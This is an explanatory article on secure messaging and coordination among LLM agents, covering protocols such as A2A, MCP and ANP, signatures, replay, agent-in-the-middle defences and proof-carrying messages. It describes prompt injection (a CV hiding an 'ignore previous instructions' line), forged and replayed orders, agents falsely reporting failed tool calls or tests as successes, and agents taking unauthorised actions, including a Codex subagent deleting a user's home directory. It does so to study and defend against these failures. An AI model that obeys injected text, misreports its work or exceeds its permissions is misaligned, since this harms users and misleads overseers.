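# Safe communication and coordination among AI agents in changing environments

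## Agents, messages and changing environments

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that share an environment and influence one another by sending messages. Researchers have built such systems since at least the early 1990s, for jobs like engineering design and military transport planning. Many recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and communicate in ordinary prose. Safe communication and coordination is the problem of getting these programs to act well on each other's messages when a message may be forged, false or misunderstood, and the situation may change before anyone acts on it.

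An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. In an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

### The parts of an agent system

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment they share, meaning whatever they can observe or alter, such as files, databases and web pages, or pumps and trucks if the agents control machines. C is the communication topology, which specifies who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, the rules for directing the work and combining the results.

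Each agent runs a loop, which in slightly simplified notation is:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the agent's history at step t, which begins with a statement of the task. The decision rule π (for an LLM agent, the model itself) picks an action aₜ, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and both are added to the end of the history. An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long history eventually loses some of its content. An early instruction can be lost this way unless it is copied forward.

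The agent can base its decisions only on its history, which grows only when the agent acts and observes, or when it receives a message. Meanwhile, other agents are changing the same environment. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, it therefore ends up with some stale information, which was true when someone recorded or sent it but no longer is.

A message is content that one agent sends to another, such as a report, a question or an order. It affects the environment only through what the receiver does next. An agent working alone keeps its whole history in one place, but Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that a team has to compress what each member knows into messages, which loses some of the information.

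They compare four topologies. In an independent team, the members don't communicate with each other, and each sends its result to an aggregator, which in their set-up only joins the results together. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among workers and combines their results, and the workers exchange messages only with it. In a decentralised team, every agent can message every other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. Ten agents in a full mesh have 90 one-way links, while an orchestrator with nine workers needs 18. But the number of links is a poor guide to overhead. Relative to a single agent, the researchers measured an overhead of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams.

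The orchestration policy determines how to combine the workers' answers (by majority vote, for example), whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Kim, Gu and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing what the agents do. Agents can exchange many messages with little coordination.

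### A relief team whose order changes

This example of a small relief team after a flood is modelled on a simulation in *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026). A coordinator (the orchestrator) takes orders from a relief agency. A repair agent directs a crew that fixes pipes and pumps, and a supply agent runs the warehouse and the trucks. In the morning, the agency orders the team to repair the town's water network. At noon, it tells them to leave the repairs and deliver bottled water instead. A restriction against using the river road applies to everyone all day.

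The coordinator now has to tell the other agents. Its message is fixed when sent, but the receiver may act on it much later, after the message has arrived and waited in a queue and the receiver has finished its current job. Five kinds of things can change in that time.

The most obvious thing that can change is the state of the world. The supply agent reports that the north bridge is open, and an hour later the flood destroys it. No agent lied or made a mistake, but a truck is now heading for the missing bridge.

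The objective can also change, as it does here at noon. Changing it does not cancel the jobs that the coordinator assigned under the old objective. The repair agent will keep working through its list of pipes until it learns of the new order and replaces its plan.

The group's membership can also change. A second supply agent from a neighbouring agency might join at one o'clock with a copy of the morning's briefing, or the repair agent might drop out and leave half-finished jobs that the others still count as taken. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe this sort of team in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, using the example of robots from separate agencies working together in a disaster. Such teams form and dissolve as the task requires, and may take in members that nobody has vetted.

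Communication links fail and recover. If the radio mast goes down, the coordinator hears nothing from the repair agent and cannot tell from the silence whether the agent has stopped, is still mending pipes, or has received the new order and is loading water.

Authority can also change hands while a message is in transit. If the agency hands control of the roads to the police at two o'clock, a road order that the coordinator sent at half past one may reach the supply agent after the coordinator has lost the right to give it. The order is then genuine but no longer valid. Agents from different organisations may have no common authority to ask, and Ko and colleagues warn that without one, agents cannot readily check each other's identity or credentials, which makes impersonation easier.

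With only three members and one change of plan, the team can already fail in at least six ways:

- A forged order: an outsider writes to the supply agent in the coordinator's name that the river road is now open, and the trucks take it.
- An altered order: the coordinator sends water to the east camp, someone changes "east" to "west" on the way, and the east camp gets none.
- A false report: the repair agent reports that a pump works when it does not, so the coordinator sends no bottled water to that district.
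- A dropped restriction: the coordinator shortens the new order before passing it on and leaves out the river road, which happens to be the quickest route.
- A late message: the repair agent gets the noon order at three and has spent the time in between on repairs that nobody wants any more.
- A clash of plans: both agents have the new order, and each builds a sensible delivery plan around the same truck.

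Verifying who wrote each message and checking that nobody changed it in transit would stop the forged order and the altered one, but would not help with the other four cases, in which every message is genuine.

### From performatives to free text

In the 1990s researchers developed special-purpose languages for agents to communicate in. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which came from a programme supported by ARPA, the US defence research agency. A KQML message contains a performative, a word that marks the message as an assertion, question or command, and fields such as the receiver and the language of the content. These wrap the content, which can be in any formal language the two agents share. In the paper's example, a query about the price of IBM shares, the performative "ask-one"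 requests a single answer, while "monitor", with the same content, requests a new answer every time the price changes. Programs called routers carried the messages without processing the content. Finin and colleagues used KQML to connect a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a case-based reasoning tool for military transport logistics, which had not been designed to work together.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a body of companies and universities, made a standard along the same lines. In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) lists 13 fields, of which only the performative is compulsory. The coordinator's noon order might look like this, in simplified form:

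```
(request
  :sender coordinator
  :receiver supply-agent
  :content (deliver bottled-water east-camp)
  :conversation-id relief-07
  :reply-by 14:00)
```

An agent that wishes to stay anonymous may leave the sender out, and none of the 13 fields holds a signature that would let the receiver verify a sender's name. FIPA's companion *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines 22 kinds of message by what the sender believes and intends. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender must believe it, must want the receiver to believe it, and must not already think that the receiver knows. Whether the receiver then believes it depends on how much it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable. FIPA expressly put insincere senders outside the scope of the specification, which is a large omission for safety. "Cancel" also does less than the relief team would expect. By sending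 it, the coordinator conveys only that it no longer wants the repair done. To halt the work, it must send a separate request to stop, which the repair agent is free to ignore.

Other research has let agents learn their own signals instead of giving them a designed language. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents by trial and error on a shared reward. Each agent saw only part of the situation and could send signals over a narrow channel, and the signals had no preset meaning. Learning to communicate this way is hard at first because a useful signal earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. One of their methods, differentiable inter-agent learning, avoids this problem by letting agents send real numbers during training, so that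 the receiver's error can flow back through the channel and correct the sender directly. After training, the agents use discrete signals (any number above zero becomes a 1). The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) connects this work on learned messages with newer systems in which LLM agents exchange their internal numerical representations instead of text.

Most LLM agents write to each other in ordinary prose. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, observes that the popular frameworks for building teams of agents pass plain strings or function calls between members, although newer protocols such as A2A and MCP standardise some of the packaging. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) notes that a human supervisor can read prose without decoding it, unlike learned numeric messages. Prose also lets agents discuss things for which nobody has defined a vocabulary.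 But it is ambiguous, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, question how LLM agents can avoid the misreadings that formal languages were meant to prevent. Prose may also be less efficient. In a small test by Prakash, with 20 tasks per condition, messages with typed fields used an average of 765 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,215 for prose, with no measurable loss of quality.

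### One channel for data and instructions

The older languages did little to prevent lying or impersonation, but they did separate the type of a message from its content. A program that receives an "inform" can store the content as a claim about the world. It will not execute that content as an order, whatever the wording, unless its programmers gave it a way to do so. Plain text lacks this separation, so the coordinator's order, the repair agent's report and a web page quoted in the report all reach the model as one run of text, and the model has to work out which parts to obey.

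This allows prompt injection, in which text placed in an LLM agent's input makes it follow instructions its principal did not give. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

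SQL injection is a similar, older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that LLMs allow no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or labelling the data for it, reduces the risk but does not remove it. David C advises treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that outsiders can trick into using its powers for them, and using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement to limit what it can do. For the relief team, that software could be a route planner that rejects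 the river road whatever anyone writes.

Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models identify the speaker by how the text sounds rather than by its label. This finding concerns roles within a single model's input. If the same holds for messages between agents, which seems likely, an attacker might be able to forge an order to the supply agent just by writing like the coordinator, without breaking into any system.

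Teams also have a difficulty that the recruiter does not. The recruiter should never take orders from a CV, so a designer can at least aim to have it treat every CV as pure data. The supply agent cannot treat the coordinator's messages that way, because its job is to obey them. Messages from other teammates often mix reports with instructions, as when the repair agent writes that a main has burst and that trucks should stay off Mill Lane. Even if the report is correct, the supply agent cannot tell from the wording whether the repair agent has any authority over the trucks.

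## Proving who sent a message and that it arrived unaltered

To catch a forged or altered order, the supply agent has to check that the message comes from the sender it names (authenticity) and arrives as the sender wrote it (message integrity). The cryptographic techniques for this are old, and online banks rely on them. Agent protocols have adopted them unevenly, often as options that developers can leave switched off.

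### One message from discovery to checking

Suppose the coordinator wants to order water from a neighbouring agency's supply agent, and the two agents have never been in contact.

The coordinator first has to find the other agent, which it can do through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Under A2A, the supply agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The coordinator has to read this card before it has any reason to trust it. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, anyone who can swap the card can redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement. Signing the card prevents this, but AG2 has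 separate settings for signing and checking cards, and a developer has to turn on both. Many cards also have a more basic problem, which is that standard-compliant clients can't read them. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, of which only ten had a readable one.

Next, the coordinator must verify whose card it has. Each agent keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a signed A2A card identifies the public key that verifies it and where to fetch that key. But if the coordinator trusts any location the card lists, a forger can sign a fake card and link to their own key. The coordinator therefore needs to get the key from a source it already trusts, such as a certificate authority or an earlier exchange between the two agencies.

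The coordinator can then sign its order. Two programs may write the same content with different spacing or field order, so the coordinator's software first puts the message into a standard form. The software then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes, and signs it with the private key. If anyone changes "east" to "west", the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. The key should stay out of the language model's reach, because an outsider might trick the model into revealing it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a separate service that holds all the keys and signs only in the name of the agent calling it.

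The order travels over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that secure websites use. In ordinary TLS, the server proves its identity to the client, and in mutual TLS both sides do so. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a TLS certificate only ties a key to a domain name. It doesn't show the coordinator who built the supply agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use.

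Finally, the receiver checks the signature and the other fields. Ordinary software should do this before the model reads any of the text, because the text could persuade the model to skip the check.

### Why a signature is not enough

A valid signature proves that the sender once wrote the message. It does not prevent replay, in which someone resends an old, genuine message so that the receiver acts on it a second time or in the wrong context. Preventing replay requires several more fields in the message, and the signature has to cover all of them.

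| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Signature | An outsider writing in the sender's name, or changing the message on the way |
| Timestamp | Someone delivering a genuine message long after the sender wrote it |
| Nonce, a number the sender uses only once | The receiver acting twice on one message |
| Addressee | Someone passing the message to a different agent |
| Task identifier | Someone using an approval for a different job |

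Here is an example adapted from a refund case in Ghosh's paper. A payments agent receives this approval:

```
from:       approvals-agent
to:         payments-agent
approve:    refund of $120
task:       order 81
time:       10:00:00
nonce:      58213
signature:  (covers all the lines above)
```

The payments agent accepts messages up to five minutes old. It pays the refund at 10:00 and adds the approval's nonce, 58213, to its list of used nonces. At 10:03 someone with a copy of the approval sends it again. The payments agent finds the nonce on its list and refuses the message.

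Without the nonce, the signature would still be valid at 10:03, the time would be within the five minutes, and the addressee and order would be correct, so the payments agent would pay another $120. It could not refuse just because order 81 had already had a refund, since two partial refunds on one order may both be legitimate.

The nonce check also depends on the timestamp. Without a time limit, the payments agent would have to store every nonce forever, and if a restart wiped its list, last month's approvals would work again. With the limit, it needs to store only the nonces from the last five minutes. This requires the two agents' clocks to agree reasonably well. If several copies of the payments agent share the work, they also need to share one list, or an attacker could send a used approval to a copy that has no record of it. Ghosh's design assumes both conditions. A five-minute limit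 may suit payments, but the relief team would lose genuine orders whenever the radio mast was down for longer.

### What A2A, MCP and ANP protect

A2A, now at version 1.0, authenticates connections by having an agent prove its identity to the agent it calls, using an access token, an API key or mutual TLS. The optional card signature covers only the card, and Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *A2ABreak* that the messages themselves carry no identity. If the coordinator sends a request to the supply agent, which passes it to a trucking agent, the trucking agent can verify only that the supply agent called.

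The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects a model to tools and data sources. Authorisation is optional in MCP, according to a draft of its specification. When developers use authorisation over the web, it relies on OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues a token that gives access to a particular service. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July requires these servers to implement OAuth 2.1. According to its changelog, a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July version as a security-hardening release that made earlier fixes mandatory. The fixes address audience confusion, in which a server accepts a token meant for a different one, and confused deputies, which are programs tricked into misusing their access.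 These rules control who may use a tool, but Zou and colleagues observe that the core of MCP still does not define an identity for agents or a way for two agents to authenticate each other.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) protects individual messages better than either. As Ghosh describes it, the sender signs each request with a key tied to its decentralised identifier, which is bound to a public key and needs no central registry. The receiver enforces a time limit and keeps a list of used nonces. Under ANP's specification, authenticating a sender does not establish that it is authorised to make the request. Zou and colleagues find that ANP's white paper covers identity and discovery more fully than access control and accountability.

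Prakash's LDP likewise puts a signature and a nonce on every message, and adds "trust domains", groups of agents that recognise the same identities and policies. LDP detected 96% of 100 simulated attacks, while A2A detected 6%. Prakash cautions that these figures reflect how the protocols are designed, so they are weak evidence of how well LDP would work against a real attacker.

### Weaknesses that remain when everyone follows the rules

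Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks on A2A by an agent that has logged in properly and obeys every rule, assuming all optional protections, including card signing, were switched on. They used language models to turn the written specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, searched the map for possible attacks, and checked whether any rule already prevented each one. Of 17 candidates, 11 survived review by three of the researchers. They discuss three of these attacks in detail.

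A2A lets agents group related tasks under a context identifier, but its specification does not assign each context an owner. Another client that knows the identifier can add tasks to the context and receive answers based on someone else's conversation. Binding each context to its creator and refusing anyone the creator has not authorised prevents this.

A2A checks identity one hop at a time, which creates another problem. When an agent far down a chain asks for a password or token, the request appears to the user to come from the first agent, and any agent in between can keep and reuse the credential. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of who started the task and which agents have passed it on. They would also restrict each credential to one service and one sender, so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

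The last problem is that agents describe their own skills. A signed card proves who published the description but not that it is true, so a client could hand confidential data to an agent that cannot do the job. The proposed remedy is a signed statement from a third party, which the client checks with keys from a source it configured in advance.

The researchers built formal models of all three cases. Each model produced a violation with A2A's existing protections and none once they added the remedy, which is good evidence for these three cases. The completeness of the list of 11 is less certain. The paper reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision (73.3% here) with the share of real weaknesses found. These figures imply that the tool found every real weakness, but reviewing the tool's own candidates cannot show that it missed none.

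Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found 33 weaknesses in three systems through which agents buy things and make payments. A better language model would not remove them, because they do not depend on which model an agent runs. In the most common kind, with 13 cases, the system checks who is calling but not what that caller is allowed to do. In another, a secret credential ends up in server logs, so anyone who can read the logs can impersonate the agent. Louck's remedy is a separate program that runs beside the platform and checks the traffic, including who the caller is and whether responses have been altered. It blocked every attack in four of the five classes of weakness that were visible in the traffic. It could only issue a warning about exposed credentials.

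InterSAGE, a proposal by Zou and colleagues, would rebuild agent identity more thoroughly. Its Agent Identity Card carries separate signatures for an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, so someone who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the original. Zou and colleagues have left the detailed proofs and performance tests for later papers.

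### When a gateway decrypts the traffic

TLS protects a message between the two ends of a connection, which may not be the two agents. Companies often route traffic through a gateway that handles billing, logging or access to several models. The sending agent's connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the message, reads it and sends it on over a new connection. If someone has taken over the gateway and changes the message while it is decrypted, both connections are still secure and neither agent notices. Mutual TLS does not help, because each agent correctly verifies that it is connected to the gateway.

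A signature from the coordinator would expose the change, since the gateway does not have the private key. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRROR* that issuing, storing and replacing keys is a burden when many organisations are involved, and risky in agent systems that tend to leak what they hold. Their alternative, also called MIRROR, needs no keys and defends against agent-in-the-middle attacks, which alter the messages between agents but not the agents themselves.

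With MIRROR, the sender transmits each message over several routes, such as different gateways. In the tested version, three of the five routes carry the full message and its digest, and the other two carry only the 32-byte digest. The receiver accepts a message only if at least three of the five routes deliver the same digest in time. It then takes the text from any route where the text matches that digest.

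An attacker who controls two of the five routes can alter the message on both and compute new digests to match, but the other three still agree with each other, so the receiver gets the original. An attacker who controls three can make the receiver accept the altered message. In general, if the attacker controls c of k routes, the receiver is safe if c < k/2. The digest provides no security by itself, because anyone can compute one. If one of the five routes fails by accident, the attacker needs only two to block the message. To stop replays, the sender includes a sequence number and a timestamp in what it hashes.

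Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR on general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. Without a defence, attacks on teams built with the AutoGen framework succeeded on every programming task. With MIRROR, no attacks succeeded when the attacker held fewer than half of the routes, and all succeeded when it held more than half. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that they implemented it correctly.

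An LLM judge, a second model that reads each message and blocks suspicious ones, also stopped nearly all attacks on AutoGen and on CAMEL, another framework. It blocked no harmless outputs on AutoGen but up to 44.2% of them on CAMEL. In a separate test with a commercial model, the judge raised token use to 35 times the undefended level, while MIRROR did not raise it. MIRROR adds network traffic and some delay.

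MIRROR's protection depends on the routes being independent. If all five run through one provider, an attacker who compromises that provider controls them all. Lun and colleagues recommend that no provider, region or administrator carry a majority of the routes. Splitting five routes two, two and one across three providers, for example, leaves a majority after the loss of any one provider. But two providers may rent the same infrastructure without disclosing it. The researchers did not test independence, because their tests sent all five routes to one shared backend, and they did not compare MIRROR with signatures. Where organisations can manage keys, signatures look like the better choice, because they expose tampering even if the attacker controls every route.

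### Messages that are not text

Some agents send each other part of a model's internal state. As a language model reads, it stores arrays of numbers for each token, called the key-value (KV) cache, so that it does not have to process earlier text again. Another agent running a compatible model can load this cache and continue from there, which can give it more of what the first agent worked out than a short summary would. LDP includes a mode for sending slices of the cache, but Prakash has not yet tested this mode.

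The drawback of sending a cache is that nobody can read it. An agent might receive the sentence "the north bridge is closed" along with a cache that someone has altered, and a filter that checks only the sentence would miss the tampering. Checking the cache for unusually large numbers catches crude changes, but an attacker who knows about the check can keep the changes within the normal range.

Protecting the cache in transit is more reliable than guessing whether it looks normal. The sender can compute an HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key it shares with the receiver. The HMAC covers the identities of the sender, session and model, the visible text, the format of the arrays and a digest of their contents. If anyone changes the cache, moves it to another session or pairs it with different text, the HMAC no longer matches. Unlike MIRROR's digests, an HMAC cannot be recomputed without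 the key. It does not help if the sending agent is compromised, because that agent can produce a valid HMAC for a corrupted cache.

### Standards in late 2026

OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) among the ten main risks for agent systems. When announcing the list, OWASP (2025) wrote that spoofed messages had misdirected entire clusters of agents. It named no incident of this kind, though it did name one for memory poisoning. PointGuard AI, which sells protection against such attacks, recommends mutual authentication, signed messages, nonces, signed Agent Cards and fixing the protocol version so that an attacker cannot force a weaker one (*OWASP ASI07*).

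In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST says current standards do not meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

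The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. In non-binding votes at a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants supported forming a working group on agent communication by 154 to 51, but opposed its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38 (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). The proposed group would leave identity and authorisation to existing IETF groups. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), similarly applies OAuth and existing standards for software identity to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on how bots prove their identity to websites, but its scope excludes agent-to-agent interfaces.

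At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an investigator may need to know who was responsible for an agent after its sessions have ended and its credentials have expired. Better credentials alone would not solve this problem. He asked whether the new group would treat lasting ownership as a gap or assume that another group was handling it.

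## When a genuine message is false, unauthorised or incomplete

If the repair agent signs its false report about the pump, the signature verifies, and the receiver can be certain who sent the report. A lying agent that signs with its own key "signs its own lie", as Ghosh puts it. An honest agent that has been deceived also puts a valid signature on a false report.

LLM agents are especially prone to sending false messages. Prompt injection can steer them, and even without an attacker they sometimes report that a failed tool call succeeded. A genuine message can also ask for something the sender has no right to, or leave out a restriction the receiver needed. In all these cases, the receiver needs some way to check the content.

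### Evidence that the sender did not write

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), lets an agent attach evidence to its claims about what has happened. Take an agent A that asks a payments agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that Alice, a member of staff, approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, and that the refund software passed its tests. PCM handles this in five steps:

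1. Before A uses a tool, it must ask the signer, PCM's key-holding service, which A does not control. The signer can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person first.
2. The signer records its decision, any answer from a person and the result of the call in an append-only log. A cannot write to this log, and nobody can change an old record without leaving a trace.
3. For calls that matter, another program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
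4. When A writes to B, it attaches the records that support its claims, with proof that they are in the log. The signer then signs the whole message.
5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records against public keys it already trusts, without contacting A or the signer.

The proof in step 4 is an inclusion proof, which browsers' certificate logs also use. The signer computes a digest of every record, then a digest of each pair of digests, and keeps combining pairs until only one digest, the root, remains. Changing any record would change the root. The signer signs the root along with the number of records. To show that a record is in the log, A sends B the record and the neighbouring digest at each level. B recomputes the root from these and compares it with the signed one. A log of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ neighbouring digests, so four are enough for nine records and 20 for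 a million. B sees only the records that A chose to send.

B then gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven: the evidence verifies, and a record that someone other than A wrote establishes exactly what A claims.
- Unproven: A sent no evidence, or the only matching record is A's own report, or the record shows less than A claims (an attempt to connect to a server, say, when A claims to have reached it).
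- Failed: the evidence does not verify, or it contradicts the claim, or no record in it matches, or the claim is malformed.

One failed claim is enough for B to reject the message. If no claim failed but some are unproven, B may read the message but should treat the unproven claims as only A's word. Suppose Alice's approval is in the log and A ran the tests itself. B then has proof of the approval but only A's word about the tests. If an executor had run the tests successfully, B would have proof of both.

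An agent's own report never counts as proof. The signer determines who wrote a record from the connection on which the result arrived, so it makes no difference if the agent writes "run by the executor" in its report.

Most of the difficulty lies in matching records to claims. The command `pytest || true` runs a test suite but reports success whether or not the tests pass, so an executor could accurately record that the command succeeded even if the tests failed. PCM therefore accepts only a single plain test command from a fixed list. Approvals have a similar problem, because agents name their own tool calls. In an early draft of PCM, an agent could name a file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve the read, and then cite that approval as if it were for the refund. The sender now has to provide three linked records: the approval, the question the person answered, and the action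 the question was about.

### A test with 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, in which tools ran tests, fetched pages and wrote files, and people approved or refused requests. Of these, 712 were lies in 16 classes, including invented events, failures reported as successes, evidence from another agent's run and expired permissions.

PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 relied on stale evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run even though the suite had since failed after a code change. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. A log record can show that an event happened but can't rule out later changes, and the sender chooses which records to disclose. Ghosh advises receivers to refuse evidence above a certain age.

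Plain A2A accepted all 712 lies because it has no way to check claims of this kind. Checking only the message's signature let through 643. Ghosh also modelled six deployed protocols, and the models accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies. The model of AP2, Google's payment protocol, accepted the fewest. AP2 carries signed records of who authorised a purchase, so it rejected most of the lies about authority. It rejected none of the 450 lies about tests, servers and files, which it was not designed to check.

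These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because Ghosh designed the protocol, built the benchmark and chose the classes of lie. On the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. That version of the benchmark exposed three flaws in PCM, one of which let a sender justify a $50 refund with an approval for $5. Ghosh fixed them, added messages to exercise the fixes and ran the benchmark again, so the final score comes mostly from cases already used to test PCM. The competing protocols were models that Ghosh wrote from their specifications, and everything ran on one computer. On the other hand, Ghosh set the pass marks in advance and reports missing two of them, which required PCM to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims. It proved 97.4%, because it counted a "page not found" reply as a failure to reach the server.

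PCM also depends completely on the signer. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can write messages in any agent's name, invent approvals and fabricate the log behind them. B can verify that the signer signed a record, but not that the record is accurate. B has to trust the executors in the same way. This is still better than trusting every agent, because the signer is one small service with no language model, and a company can run it on a different machine from the agents.

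The present version covers only claims that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, or that it wrote a file, so it doesn't cover the repair agent's report about the pump. A future version might let an executor read a pressure sensor and log the reading, which would at least show that the repair agent had not made the number up. If the sensor were broken, the report would still be false, even though it matched the logged reading.

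### Using another agent's permissions

The supply agent has authority over the trucks, but the repair agent does not. If the repair agent writes "send truck 3 to the pumping station" and the supply agent sends it, the repair agent has used a permission that nobody gave it. This is the confused deputy problem again, now between two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the agent that holds the permission mistakes the other's request for a legitimate instruction. This can happen without an attacker or a false statement, even when the supply agent has correctly identified the sender. The most common weakness that Louck found in payment systems was checking who is calling but not what the caller is allowed to do, which leaves the same gap.

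To close this gap, the request has to include proof of permission as well as identity. PCM does this with grants, which record what an agent may do on someone's behalf. An agent that passes a grant on can narrow it but not widen it. Each grant names the agent that may use it, the kind of request it covers, the conditions, an expiry time and whether the agent may delegate. The first grant in a chain must come from a person. The signer issues it only after someone on a configured list has approved its exact terms, and that person cannot approve a grant for their own agent.

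Suppose Alice lets A issue refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and also lets it delegate. A passes part of the job to another agent, C, with a lower limit:

```
grant 1:  Alice to A   refund, amount <= $200, order = 81, until 18:00
grant 2:  A to C       refund, amount <= $150, order = 81, until 17:30
request:  C to B       refund, amount  = $120, order = 81, at 17:10
```

B checks the whole chain. The second grant validly narrows the first because its limit is no higher, its order number is the same, and it expires earlier. The request for $120 is within both limits and arrives before either grant expires, so B accepts it. If C asked for $180, B would refuse, although Alice's own limit would allow that amount. If A tried to give C a limit of $250, the signer would refuse to sign the grant. It would also refuse if A left out the order number, because without that condition C could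 refund any order.

The general rule is short. Let S(g) be the set of requests that satisfy every condition of grant g. A chain g₀, g₁, …, gₙ is valid only if

S(gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ S(g₁) ⊆ S(g₀)

and the request itself must belong to S(gₙ). Delegation can therefore never add a request that the person did not approve. The receiver repeats the signer's check instead of relying on it. To simulate a faulty signer, Ghosh signed 11 improper grants with the genuine key, and the receiver rejected them all.

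A grant limits what an agent can do but does not make the agent honest. If someone hijacks C, C can still ask for $150 when the customer should get $120. The conditions also apply to each request separately, so C could ask for $120 twice before 17:30 and both requests would be within the grant. Capping the total requires a counter outside the grant.

PCM has no way to withdraw a grant, so the first grant in a chain can last at most 24 hours. Withdrawal is difficult in any system with long-running tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that checking permissions at the start of a task is not enough, and that a change to them partway through has to interrupt the agents already at work. It also describes orphaned instances, agents that keep running after someone shuts down the supervisor that started them.

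### When the permission does not survive delegation

In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had never authorised. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as an example of a wider problem, in which an orchestrator passes on the goal of a task but the limits that came with it can get lost.

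One experiment tested AI agents on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker in any of them. Each task combined work the agents had to do with actions the user had reserved, which the agents had no permission to take. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while having access to a tool for faxing it that it was not allowed to use. Teams with one layer of supervisors carried out a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three layers did so in 19.8%. A single agent with the same tools stayed at or below 1%, as did networks of equal agents with no supervisor. Those networks also finished less of the required work, completing 86.1% of tasks compared with 97.1% for the supervised teams. The deeper teams had more agents and more handoffs as well as more layers, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the higher rate of reserved actions.

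Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In the first, software checks every pending action against the user's original request. In the second, agents pass a policy along with the task, and each agent may narrow the policy but not widen it, as with PCM's grants. The first defence reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models they tried and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second blocked up to 54.5% of the actions that the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

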